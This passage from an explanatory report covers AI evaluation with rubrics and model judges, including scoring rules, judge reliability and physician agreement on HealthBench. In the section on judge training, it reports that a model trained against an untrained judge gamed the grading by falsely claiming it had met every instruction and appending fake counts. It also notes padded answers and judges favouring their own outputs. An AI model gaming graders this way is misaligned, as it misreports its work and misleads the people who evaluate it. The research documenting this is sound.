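PaperBench's usual method is a compromise that may suit criteria of this kind. The judge is given the neighboring criteria but grades only one, so it can match each mistake to the right criterion without having to grade them all at once.

### Reasoning, wording and repeated votes

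Asking the judge to reason before giving its verdict helped in every comparison that Pan and colleagues ran on the combined sample. It added 6.7 points for GPT-4.1 and 8.4 for Qwen2.5-32B when each call covered one criterion, and 7.0 and 9.0 when each call covered the whole list. Neither model reasons by default, as most leading models now do, so asking for reasoning probably helps less today.

The effect of the wording is harder to predict. Peng and colleagues compared their usual prompt with two variants. A flexible one told the judge to accept equivalent wording, and a strict one told it to accept only explicit and complete evidence. The table shows how many points each judge gained or lost, with the best coding judge first:

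| Judge | Reports, flexible | Reports, strict | Coding, flexible | Coding, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | +1.8 | −4.0 | −2.5 | −9.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −1.3 | −2.5 | −8.1 | −1.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | +2.4 | −2.9 | −4.1 | −4.6 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | −0.3 | +1.0 | +1.8 | +2.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.5 | −2.6 | −5.6 | +8.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.7 | +0.4 | −5.2 | +11.8 |

The researchers conclude that weaker judges are more sensitive to wording. The coding results only partly support this, because Kimi K2.6, the strongest of the six, lost 9.2 points with the strict prompt. Alternatively, the two weakest judges may have been too lenient and needed the strict wording, while Kimi was already strict enough.

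This test used a fifth of the benchmark, which would include only about 29 unmet coding criteria, or seven per category. Changing the verdict on one of them moves the overall score by almost two points, so even the largest changes in the table could come from a handful of verdicts. Anyone who changes a judge's prompt should still retest the judge on labeled cases.

Peng and colleagues also had each judge grade the same case several times and took the majority verdict. This helped a little on research reports and more on coding sessions, and nearly all of the gain came from the first three to five votes. Repeated votes remove errors that a judge makes only some of the time, but they don't help when it misreads a criterion the same way every time.

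### A judge trained on human verdicts

He and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to act as a judge for training other models to follow instructions. The training data were annotators' verdicts and reasons, like those for the hiking-trail rubric in the previous section. The model first learned to imitate these gradings on about 5,000 prompts. It was then trained with reinforcement learning on about 14,000 prompts, where its reward was the share of its verdicts that matched the expert's.

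On separate test cases, the judge's F1 score rose from 0.515 before training to 0.656 after the first stage and 0.728 after the second. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.723 without this training, so the training brought a weak judge level with a good general model of early 2025. It is unclear how much the same training would improve a strong judge.

AdvancedIF also uses o3-mini as the judge for its published scores. o3-mini's verdicts matched people's well enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but with an F1 of 0.72, many of its verdicts on individual answers could be wrong.

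Training also made the judge harder to fool. A model that learned from the untrained judge's verdicts began claiming in its answers that it had followed all instructions. In one example, it wrote the invitation to the dragon-themed party, exceeded the limit on exclamation points, and kept appending "revised" versions and false counts. The model that learned from the trained judge wrote a normal invitation. He and colleagues also added two criteria to every rubric, one against such self-praise and one against answers that break off mid-sentence. They report that these additions solved the problem in their experiments.

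### How PaperBench and SWE Atlas checked their judges

To test the PaperBench judge, Starace and colleagues graded five partial replications by hand against the full rubrics. The table shows how well several models matched these verdicts, as F1 scores for all criteria and for each of the three types:

| Judge | All | Code looks correct | Code ran | Results match | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
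| Random verdicts | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 | $0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.78 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 | $120 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 | $830 |

PaperBench uses o3-mini as its judge, which was almost as accurate as o1 at less than a tenth of the cost. An expert would need an estimated 12 hours or so to grade each paper, which would cost about $1,200 at $100 an hour.

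The judges were best at comparing results and worst at deciding whether code was correct by reading it. The AI agents earned most of their points for code, so their reported scores depended mainly on the least reliable type of verdict. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent in the main test, met 35% of the code criteria by weight but only about 1% of the results criteria.

Starace and colleagues treated the human grading as perfect, so the figure of 0.83 doesn't show how close the judge came to the level of agreement between two experts. All of these judges date from early 2025 or earlier, and today's models would very likely do better.

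For SWE Atlas, Raghavendra and colleagues compared three model judges with people on 200 verdicts from all three types of task. Claude Opus 4.5 agreed with people most closely, with a kappa of 0.88, followed by GPT-5 with 0.84 and Gemini 3 Pro with 0.78. They used Opus as the benchmark's judge. With only 200 verdicts, its lead over GPT-5 could be due to chance. Opus also wrote some of the answers it judged, though its close agreement with people limits how much it could have favored them.

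These figures are high for such long and technical material. Raghavendra and colleagues credit the rubrics, in which each criterion checks one thing and needs no outside explanation. Removing criteria that experts found ambiguous probably helped too, as it did in RuVerBench.

### Consistency and accuracy

Raghavendra and colleagues also had Opus 4.5 grade the same 30 answers five times. It gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of 510 criteria, with a kappa of 0.98 between runs. Without this stability, a model's benchmark score would change each time someone ran the judge.

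Tkachenko and colleagues measured a judge's consistency and its agreement with more than 3,400 expert verdicts from ProfBench, a set of professional tasks in fields such as finance and physics. Over eight runs, GPT-5 mini agreed with itself on 97.2% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.94, but its kappa with the experts was 0.58. A majority vote across runs could hardly have improved its agreement with the experts, because so few of its verdicts changed from run to run.

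A stronger judge did not help either. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all had kappas between 0.56 and 0.58 with the same prompt. When different judges have such similar kappas, the labels or the criteria may be limiting agreement. For example, an expert may have applied a standard that the criterion doesn't state. The models may also all lack the same professional knowledge.

Tkachenko and colleagues also had non-experts relabel 367 of the criteria. The non-experts agreed with the experts only 64% of the time, with a kappa of 0.28, while GPT-5 mini agreed with them 72.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.46, on the same criteria. This result fits both explanations, and having a second group of experts label the criteria would show which is right. It is also a reason not to test a judge of professional work against whatever graders are available, since the non-experts here would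 have been a worse standard than the judge.

### What happens when the judge changes

Pan and colleagues had three model judges grade the same answers by a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to instructions from CFBench, a Chinese benchmark. When the judges graded all the criteria in one call without reasoning, GPT-5.1 marked 55% of them as met and GPT-4o marked 80%. When they graded one criterion per call with reasoning, the three scores ranged from 62% to 74%. This narrowed the gap from 25 points to 12, which is still larger than the difference between many neighboring models on a leaderboard.

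As on ResearcherBench, the order of models can be much more stable than their scores. Tkachenko and colleagues trained two versions of a small model and graded their answers to HealthBench questions with three judges, using the rubrics that physicians had written:

| Judge | First version | Second version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.708 | 0.739 | 0.032 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.648 | 0.675 | 0.027 |
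| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.536 | 0.571 | 0.035 |

Changing the judge moved each score by about 0.17, but the second version's lead stayed roughly the same. The two versions came from the same base model and probably wrote in similar ways, which made a stable lead more likely. The scores of models that differ more in style might shift by different amounts.

Raghavendra and colleagues advise developers to use one exact version of the judge for all model comparisons. A published score is hard to interpret if the judge isn't named, and scores from before and after a change of judge don't belong in the same ranking unless someone has regraded the old answers with the new judge.

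## How verdicts are combined into a score

The same verdicts on the same answer can produce very different scores, depending on the rule that combines them. Suppose a man who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks a chatbot what he can take for back pain. The chatbot warns him against ibuprofen, which would raise his risk of bleeding, and suggests paracetamol. It then adds that he could skip the warfarin for a few days to be safe, which might cause a stroke. The rubric has four criteria:

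| Criterion | Points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Warns against ibuprofen and similar painkillers | +10 | met |
| Suggests paracetamol | +5 | met |
| Lists symptoms that call for a doctor | +3 | not met |
| Advises stopping warfarin without asking a doctor | −8 | met |

The next table shows this answer's score under the rules in use. The last column gives the score if the judge overlooks the advice about warfarin.

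| Rule | Score | If the judge misses the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Points with deductions (HealthBench) | 7/18 = 0.39 | 15/18 = 0.83 |
| Plain share of criteria passed | 2/4 = 0.50 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Weighted share of criteria passed | 15/26 = 0.58 | 23/26 = 0.88 |
| Tree with two equal branches (PaperBench) | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Every criterion required (AdvancedIF) | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first criterion required | pass | pass |
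| First criterion and no fault required (as in SWE Atlas) | fail | pass |

### Points with deductions

HealthBench adds up the points of all the criteria that an answer meets, including the negative ones, and divides by the positive points available:

score = (sum of points for criteria met) / (sum of all positive points).

In this example, the score is (10 + 5 − 8) / (10 + 5 + 3). Dividing by the total positive points puts long and short rubrics on the same scale, and an answer that includes everything the physicians asked for and has no faults scores 1.

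This rule lets good content make up for bad. If the chatbot had also listed the warning symptoms, it would have scored 0.56 despite its dangerous advice. How much a fault lowers the score also depends on the rest of the rubric. The advice about warfarin lowers the score by 0.44 here, but it would lower it by only 0.16 if the positive criteria added up to 50 points. GAPS avoids both problems for critical errors, since a single critical error sets the whole score to zero.

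A single conversation can have a negative score. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), HealthBench gives every conversation equal weight, however many criteria it has, and limits only the final average to the range from 0 to 1. The hemophilia answer that earned −3 of 25 points enters a model's average as −0.12, and becomes 0 only when someone reports it alone. Scores can also fall below −1. If a rubric had only 4 positive points, an answer that earned none of them and lost 8 points would score −2, which would offset the scores of two perfect answers.

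### Weighted shares and trees

Many rubrics have no deductions. The coding rubrics in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* give each criterion a weight from 1 to 3, and the score is the weighted share that a patch satisfies:

score = (sum of weights of criteria met) / (sum of all weights).

To fit this form, the last warfarin criterion has to become "does not advise stopping warfarin", with a weight of 8. Avoiding the fault now earns credit, so the denominator grows to 26 and the fault lowers the score by 0.31 instead of 0.44. An empty answer would score 0.31 because it does not advise stopping warfarin.

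A score of 0.8 on these coding rubrics is an estimate that the patch satisfies 80% of the task's requirements, weighted by importance. A patch can meet most of the criteria and still have a bug that stops the program from running, so the score is not the probability that the patch passes the tests. Scores are comparable only between patches graded with the same rubric, since another rubric for the same task might include different requirements.

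In PaperBench's tree, each parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores. In the warfarin example, one branch holds the first two criteria and scores 1, and the other holds the last two and scores 0, so the total is 0.50.

A tree stops branches with many leaves from dominating the score. A branch that counts for a quarter of the total does so whether it has two leaves or 200. However, the score then depends on how the criteria are grouped. Putting the warfarin and ibuprofen criteria in one branch and the other two in the second would raise the score from 0.50 to 0.59 without changing a verdict or a weight.

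Starace and colleagues give partial credit so that scores rise gradually as agents improve. The best agent they tested averaged 21.0%. If they had required submissions to meet every leaf criterion, all the agents and the people with machine learning doctorates would presumably have scored zero. However, a submission without the script that runs its experiments gets no credit for any execution or result criterion.

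### Rules without partial credit

The all-or-nothing rule that He and colleagues use for AdvancedIF suits instruction following, because someone who sets seven conditions often can't use an answer that breaks one. The rubric's author also doesn't have to choose weights. Some medical benchmarks are equally strict. In PhysicianBench, one of five benchmarks that *InclusionMed* (2026) uses to compare models, a model passes a case only if it passes every checkpoint.

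The drawback of pass/fail scoring is that it treats near misses and complete failures the same. On the SWE Atlas question about misdirected email replies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned a rubric score of 0.67 and Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 0.33, but both failed the task. GPT-5.4, which left out one required observation, also failed.

SWE Atlas combines tests with must-have criteria for refactoring, so clean code can't compensate for a broken program, nor can a working program compensate for messy code. But the result depends heavily on which criteria the rubric's author makes must-haves. In the warfarin example, if the warning about ibuprofen were the only must-have, an answer that might cause a stroke would pass. The refactoring rubrics reduce this risk by making every negative criterion a must-have. But if the grader then misses one fault, a fail becomes a pass, as the table's last row shows.

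Benchmarks also need a rule for combining repeated attempts. Raghavendra and colleagues ran every SWE Atlas task three times. GPT-5.4, using OpenAI's own agent software, passed 43.5% of attempts and passed 29.2% of tasks all three times. If every task had been equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have passed only about 8% of tasks all three times, so success depends mostly on the task. The choice of rule can change which model comes first. When all the models used the same simple agent software, Claude Opus 4.7 passed more attempts than GPT-5.4 (38.9% against 38.0%) but passed fewer tasks all three times (27.1% against 28.9%). Chance could explain either gap.

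### How judging errors accumulate

All-or-nothing rules magnify a judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge gives the right verdict 95% of the time, its errors are independent, and an answer meets all ten criteria in its rubric. The answer passes only if all ten verdicts are right, and the probability of that is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With 21 criteria, about the average in ComplexConstraints, the probability falls to about 34%. If the score were instead the share of criteria judged as met, an answer that met every criterion would score 0.95 on average, regardless of the rubric's length.

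Flawed answers that wrongly pass don't make up for the flawless ones that wrongly fail. An answer that misses one of the ten criteria passes only if the judge is wrong about that criterion and right about the other nine, which happens 3% of the time. If half of a model's answers were flawless and the other half each missed one criterion, its true pass rate would be 50% and its measured rate about 32%.

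Published scores can be used to estimate how often a judge wrongly rejects criteria that an answer met. Single-message prompts in AdvancedIF have 7.4 criteria on average, so a flawless model would score about 68% with a judge that was right 95% of the time. GPT-5 scored 86.9%, so the judge must have wrongly rejected no more than about 2% of the criteria that GPT-5 met, unless its errors were concentrated in a few answers. This low rate doesn't show that the judge is accurate, because a lenient judge also rejects few criteria.

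With partial credit, a single error usually matters less, but its effect depends on the criterion's weight. If the judge misses the advice about warfarin, the HealthBench score rises by 0.44, while a wrong verdict on the list of symptoms changes it by 0.17. Measures such as kappa usually count every verdict equally, so a judge with a good kappa can still produce poor scores if it makes mistakes on the criteria with the most weight.

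### Errors that remain after averaging

Averaging over many prompts reduces random error. Inspect Evals estimates the remaining uncertainty with a bootstrap. It draws 1,000 new samples from the conversation scores, each the same size as the original set and with repeats allowed, and takes the mean of each. The standard deviation of those means is the standard error. The standard error was about 0.02 for 250 HealthBench conversations, so it would be about 0.004 for all 5,000.

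The bootstrap can't detect a consistent bias in the judge. Suppose the judge accepts a share a of the criteria that answers meet, and a share b of those that they don't meet. If a model truly meets a share t, and criteria have equal weights and no deductions, its expected score is

b + (a − b) × t.

Suppose the judge marks 95% of met criteria as met (a = 0.95) and 20% of unmet criteria as met (b = 0.20). A model that meets 60% of the criteria then scores 0.65 on average, and one that meets 70% scores 0.725. Adding more prompts brings the first model's average closer to 0.65 rather than its true rate of 0.60. The judge's errors also shrink the gap between the models from 10 percentage points to 7.5.

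A similar pattern appears when Inspect Evals reruns HealthBench with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The original judge was GPT-4.1, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

| Model | Original score | Score with GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| o1 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
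| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| o3 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

Low scores rose and high scores fell, as expected if the cheaper judge makes more errors of both kinds. The other sets fit this explanation. On HealthBench Hard, where scores are low, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 0.02 to 0.21 and o1 from 0.08 to 0.18. On the consensus criteria, which models nearly always meet, error rates rose from 8–12% to around 20%. The same judge can therefore seem lenient on one set and strict on another. Some differences may have other causes, because most reruns used only 250 conversations and the Gemini model was a newer version.

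The models in the table kept their order. Bias distorts a ranking mainly when it differs between models, for example when the judge accepts vague statements more readily from a model that writes confidently. If the order is wrong for this reason, using more prompts makes it look more certain without correcting it.

### Adjusting for length

Longer answers have more chances to meet positive criteria. Sometimes they deserve the credit, but a model can also raise its score by adding every fact that a rubric might mention, which makes the answer less useful to a busy clinician. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) therefore reports HealthBench scores with an adjustment for length, using a procedure introduced with HealthBench Professional:

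adjusted score = score − c × (length − 2,000).

The length adjustment lowers the scores of answers longer than 2,000 characters and raises those of shorter ones, counting only the final answer and not the model's hidden reasoning. On a 100-point scale, each extra 500 characters lowers the score by 1.47 points on HealthBench Professional, 2.99 on HealthBench, 3.92 on HealthBench Hard and 0.20 on the consensus criteria. The prompts contain no information about the penalty. As with negative scores, the adjustment comes before averaging, and only the final mean is limited to the reporting range.

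The table combines figures from that system card and from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026):

| Model | HealthBench, raw | Mean length | Adjusted | Professional, raw | Mean length | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 2,904 | 57.7 | 51.0 | 3,616 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 4,222 | 50.9 | 48.0 | 4,863 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.7 | 2,645 | 56.8 | 50.0 | 3,400 | 45.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.7 | 2,275 | 54.0 | 51.9 | 3,308 | 48.1 |
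| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 | 57.2 | 3,818 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 1,764 | 57.0 | 64.1 | 3,228 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 1,760 | 58.3 | 68.2 | 3,185 | 64.7 |

On HealthBench, the length adjustment moves GPT-5.1 from first place to last and GPT-6 Astra from fifth to first. This result depends on the size of the penalty, which OpenAI chose. Astra overtakes GPT-5.1 once the penalty reaches about 1.5 points per 500 characters, half its actual size. On HealthBench Professional, the order is the same with and without the adjustment. Astra's lead there can't come from longer answers, since it wrote the shortest ones.

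The Korean company NAVER reports an even larger reversal in its *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026). NAVER ran its own medical model and two leading general models on HealthBench Hard without extended reasoning:

| Model | Raw | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| KMed-31B | 41.9 | 25.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.6 | 41.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.3 | 32.0 |

KMed-31B drops from first place to last. Its answers averaged about 4,100 characters, compared with 1,700 for GPT-5.6 Sol. NAVER trained KMed-31B partly on rubric scores, with no explicit limit on length.

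OpenAI's own raw score for GPT-5.6 Sol on this set was 31.1, more than 7 points below NAVER's figure, although the answers were about equally long. The two companies probably used different settings or judges.

The length adjustment deducts as much for padding as for useful warnings of the same length. It may also be too weak to discourage speculative additions. In the warfarin example, listing the symptoms would earn 3 of 18 points, or 16.7 on a scale of 100, enough to offset the deduction for about 2,800 extra characters at HealthBench's rate. An empty answer to a HealthBench Hard prompt would receive a bonus of 15.7 points, before any deductions for failing to mention something. The adjustment is most informative for answers of ordinary length and is best read alongside the raw score and mean length.

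### The choice of weights

Most weights are judgments of importance. Physicians set the points in HealthBench. In PaperBench, Starace and colleagues weighted each part by hand relative to the others at its level, by how much it contributes to the paper, not how hard it is to implement. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics*, the weights were set by an agent instructed to give extras such as changelog entries the lowest weight. The judge never saw these weights, so they couldn't influence its verdicts.

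Whether a ranking depends on the weights can often be seen from the separate results. Raghavendra and colleagues report these percentages of attempts passed in SWE Atlas, with each model using its own company's agent software:

| Model | Questions | Writing tests | Refactoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 40.8 | 44.4 | 44.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.3 | 38.5 | 48.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.0 | 31.2 | 33.8 |

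GPT-5.4 has the highest overall score. If refactoring counted for half of the total and the other two types for a quarter each, Claude Opus 4.7 would lead by about half a point. No choice of weights could put Gemini 3.1 Pro ahead of either model, because it scored lower than both on all three types. Likewise, changing the weights of criteria can reverse the order of two models only if each does better than the other on at least one criterion.

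Extreme changes to the weights can change what a benchmark measures. PaperBench has a cheaper version that grades only the code criteria, in effect giving zero weight to whether the code ran and whether the results matched the paper's. For OpenAI's o1, scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48, so a high score for code was a weak sign of a good replication overall.

It is unclear how often reasonable changes to the weights would reorder the leading models on HealthBench or PaperBench. Anyone who has the individual verdicts can check this without new grading by recalculating the scores with equal weights or a second expert's weights. If two models change places, the benchmark gives little reason to prefer either overall.

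## How far physicians agree with one another and with a model judge

Two physicians who check the same answer against the same HealthBench criterion often reach different verdicts. OpenAI collected physicians' verdicts to test its model judge, and Borgohain and Mariathas used them to study how often and why physicians disagree. The data contain 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one of the 34 consensus criteria.

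The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of cases. These rates imply a kappa of about 0.37, compared with 0.81 for the two groups who labeled RuVerBench.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Borgohain and Mariathas coded each verdict as 1 or 0, measured how much the verdicts varied, and split that variance by source. Differences between physicians would account for a large share if some physicians were much stricter than others, as would differences between criteria if some were much harder to meet.

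| Source | Share of the variance in verdicts |
|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 15.8% |
| Neither | 81.8% |

The 81.8% includes both disagreement between physicians and differences between good and bad answers that physicians agree about, because the calculation had no separate term for the answer. With two graders per case, disagreement contributes a variance of half the split rate, or about 0.11 out of a total of 0.18. By this rough estimate, disagreement over the same case makes up about 60% of the total variance, which is three-quarters of the 81.8%.

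The small share of variance due to physicians means that a few harsh graders do not cause most of the disagreement. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the split rate by only 0.06 percentage points. A few bad criteria don't cause most of it either, since the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance when the researchers analyzed splits instead of verdicts. No medical specialty differed clearly from any other.

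Disagreements between physicians are also hard to predict. Given one case where physicians disagreed and one where they agreed, a statistical model using features such as length and wording would identify the disagreement 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An evaluator therefore can't easily tell in advance which cases need a third physician.

Physicians agreed most about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split most over those in between. Part of this pattern follows from how the researchers measured quality. They used the share of physicians' verdicts that were "met", so a case with half its verdicts "met" is by definition a split. In an analysis that avoided most of this overlap, the effect remained but explained only 3% of the variation.

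For 8,526 of the cases, other physicians had already classified the uncertainty in the prompt:

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

The odds of a split between physicians (the share of split cases divided by the share of agreed ones) were about 2.5 times as high when the prompt had missing context or ambiguous phrasing. Genuine medical uncertainty did not raise the odds, possibly because physicians who know the evidence is unsettled can still agree on whether an answer makes that clear. If the user leaves out an age or a list of medicines, two physicians may picture different patients. But prompts with missing context also tend to have different criteria, such as whether the answer includes a follow-up question, and these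 may be harder to judge whatever the prompt contains.

Exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of the study's cases, so most disagreements have no majority. No physician graded the same case twice, so nobody can tell lasting differences of opinion from verdicts a physician might change the next day. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who saw the same borderline biopsies twice agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

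The results also cover only the consensus criteria. Physicians might agree more often on the criteria written for single conversations, which are more specific.

### Model judges compared with physicians

GPT-4.1, HealthBench's original judge, had a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians' verdicts. Between physicians, macro F1 ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the theme. Borgohain and Mariathas report agreement of 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between physicians and the model. These percentages are probably F1 scores too, because physicians gave the same verdict in 77.5% of cases, which is above that range.

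The result applies only to GPT-4.1 as the judge. Warner and colleagues used the cheaper GPT-5 mini instead in their version of HealthBench, and a new judge needs its own comparison with physicians.

Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) made a widely cited comparison in *MedHELM*, a collection of 35 medical benchmarks. A panel of three models and a group of 20 clinicians rated 56 answers from 1 to 5 on accuracy, completeness and clarity. The intraclass correlation was 0.47 between the panel and the clinicians and 0.43 among the clinicians. Bedi and colleagues conclude that the panel is a valid stand-in for clinicians.

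The evidence that the panel agrees with clinicians better than they agree with one another is thin. The 95% confidence interval for the panel runs from 0.10 to 0.69. On clinical notes, the clinicians agreed better with one another (0.46) than with the panel (0.31), while on patients' questions they agreed better with the panel (0.63) than with one another (0.52). Even BERTScore, which only measures how similar an answer is to a reference text, exceeded the clinicians' overall agreement with one another, at 0.44.

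The comparison also favors the panel. Bedi and colleagues compared the panel with the clinicians' average rating, but compared the clinicians with one another in pairs. An average contains less random error than a single rating, so it is easier to agree with. By a rough calculation, a clinician compared with the average of two colleagues would have scored about 0.5, slightly above the panel.

How well a model judge compares with physicians depends on how physicians' agreement is measured. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, by Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), ten physicians marked short answers to 200 questions as correct or incorrect. Their average kappa was 0.61 between pairs of physicians, but 0.71 between each physician and the majority of the other nine. The best model judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.69 with the majority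 of all ten, so it looks better than a physician if compared with the pairwise average, but only about equal if compared with the majority-based one. GPT-5.4 Mini's kappa of 0.62 is slightly above the pairwise average but well below the majority-based one.

*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, has the same problem. It set the threshold for judges at 0.756, the macro F1 between two physicians, but tested the judges against adjudicated labels. The two physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898 against those labels, partly because the labels came from their verdicts. A judge could therefore pass with a score well below either physician's.

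Other comparisons treat physicians and model judges more equally. *JHealthBench-L* also tested judges on 52 cases from the original HealthBench data. *ClinConsensus* has 82,500 verdicts from each of two groups of physicians on the same answers. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a senior ophthalmologist, a trainee and a model judge rated answers to questions about eye conditions.

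| Test | Measure | Judge with clinicians | Clinicians with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 HealthBench cases | Macro F1 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| *ClinConsensus*, GPT-5.1 as judge | Macro F1 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Eye questions, accuracy | Kappa | 0.79 and 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Eye questions, completeness | Kappa | 0.44 and 0.47 | 0.57 |

In these tests, model judges agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with one another, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. The judges seem to do best when the question is narrow. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), ten models voted on whether a clinical summary contained a particular fact. Their vote had a kappa of 0.81 with the majority of seven physicians, compared with 0.67 for a single physician, though the confidence intervals overlap.

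Many studies report only how well the model judge agrees with experts. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found agreement rates of 66% to 96% in 13 studies, with a median of 83%. Whether 83% is good depends on how often the experts would have agreed with one another.

### Is matching physicians good enough?

Researchers often treat a judge as good enough if it agrees with physicians as often as they agree with each other. There is a sound argument for this. Suppose every case has a correct verdict, each physician reaches it 87% of the time, and their errors are independent. Two physicians then agree on 0.87² + 0.13² = 77% of cases, about the rate in HealthBench. A judge that is also right 87% of the time agrees with each physician equally often, and a less accurate judge agrees less. Under these assumptions, a judge that matches the physicians' level of agreement is as accurate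 as a physician, so anyone who would accept one physician's grading should accept the judge's, which costs much less.

Borgohain and Mariathas go further and suggest that GPT-4.1's score of 0.709 mostly reflects a ceiling set by the physicians' disagreement. Their disagreement does set a ceiling, but that ceiling is higher than the level at which physicians agree with one another. In the example above, a perfect judge would agree with each physician 87% of the time, while the physicians would agree with one another 77% of the time.

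When two physicians disagree on a HealthBench case, any judge must contradict one of them. Given how often they disagree, no judge can match more than about 89% of their verdicts. If every case had two graders, the highest possible macro F1 for a judge would be about 0.86, while the physicians' macro F1 with one another would be about 0.68. GPT-4.1 is therefore roughly at the human level, and a judge could score considerably higher. The comparison is approximate because OpenAI may have averaged its scores differently.

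*ClinConsensus* trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on physicians' verdicts, and the resulting judge agreed with physicians more closely than they agreed with each other. On answers from models it had not seen in training, its macro F1 averaged 0.83 against the two groups of physicians, compared with 0.77 between the groups. A judge can do this by learning what physicians have in common without copying their individual mistakes.

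### Errors in the same direction

The argument for accepting the model judge assumes that grading errors are independent. When many physicians grade, one who is too strict partly offsets another who is too lenient, but a single model judge grades everything, so its biases affect every score.

In *ClinConsensus*, GPT-5.1's macro F1 was almost as high as the physicians'. But GPT-5.1 marked only 36.9% of criteria as met, while the two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%, so using it instead of physicians would lower the average score by 14 to 17 points.

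Several model judges can share an error. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations. Four model judges then decided whether answers from four models dealt appropriately with the missing information. Two clinicians independently graded 50 of the answers and passed 52% and 70% of them, agreeing with a kappa of 0.47. The judges passed between 66% and 84%.

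The judge Grok 4.3 had kappas of 0.55 and 0.45 with the two clinicians, about as good as the clinicians' agreement with each other. GPT-5.5 disagreed with the stricter clinician on 18 answers and was more lenient on 17 of them. The stricter clinician also rejected about a quarter of the 31 answers that all four judges passed, and a vote among the judges could not have caught these cases.

The sample is small, and the more lenient clinician passed more answers than Grok did. The deletions were also crude, since 14 of the 33 different prompts could still be answered afterwards. The result is a reason to watch for shared leniency, but it doesn't give a good estimate of its size.

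A model judge can also favor its own answers, which an outside physician has no reason to do. Philipp and colleagues found that four of five models marked their own answers correct 8 to 16 percentage points more often than judges from other model families did. In Afrasyab's test, GPT-5.5 ranked second of the four models when it was the only judge and third when only other companies' models graded it. GPT-5.5's general leniency as a judge accounted for part of that change.

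### Rare but dangerous mistakes

Overall agreement can be high even if a judge misses every rare but dangerous mistake, as it was for the judge in the first section that marked every criterion as met.

Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, tested six open-weight models as judges of German hospital texts. One task was to find errors in letters to cancer patients. The judges generally agreed well with experts, with a median of about 0.84 on a measure that, like kappa, corrects for chance. But the share of major or critical errors they found ranged from 13% to 90%, depending on the model and the prompt. The version that found 90% had the lowest agreement, 0.52, because it also raised many false alarms, so choosing a judge by agreement would have ruled it out.

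A model judge can also miss a rare type of answer, even when it agrees closely with physicians on the main question. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tests whether models give in to pressure from simulated emergency patients. On that question, a panel of three model judges had kappas of 0.96 and 0.94 with two clinicians, at least as high as the clinicians' 0.94 with each other. But the clinicians also classified 5% and 11% of the conversations as avoidance, a third category that the panel never used.

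*AI Consilium* (2026) recommends testing a judge separately on each criterion, citing a study in which the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. To test a judge on safety, an evaluator would also need a test set with many more dangerous answers than occur naturally, since a random sample may contain almost none.

### What counts as correct when experts split

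The 87% example assumed that each case has a correct verdict, but some may not. Suppose a criterion asks whether an answer explains a diagnosis in plain language, and the answer uses the word "benign". A physician may think both verdicts are reasonable but still has to choose one. If one physician passes borderline answers and another fails them, a model judge can look accurate when compared with the first physician just because it also passes them.

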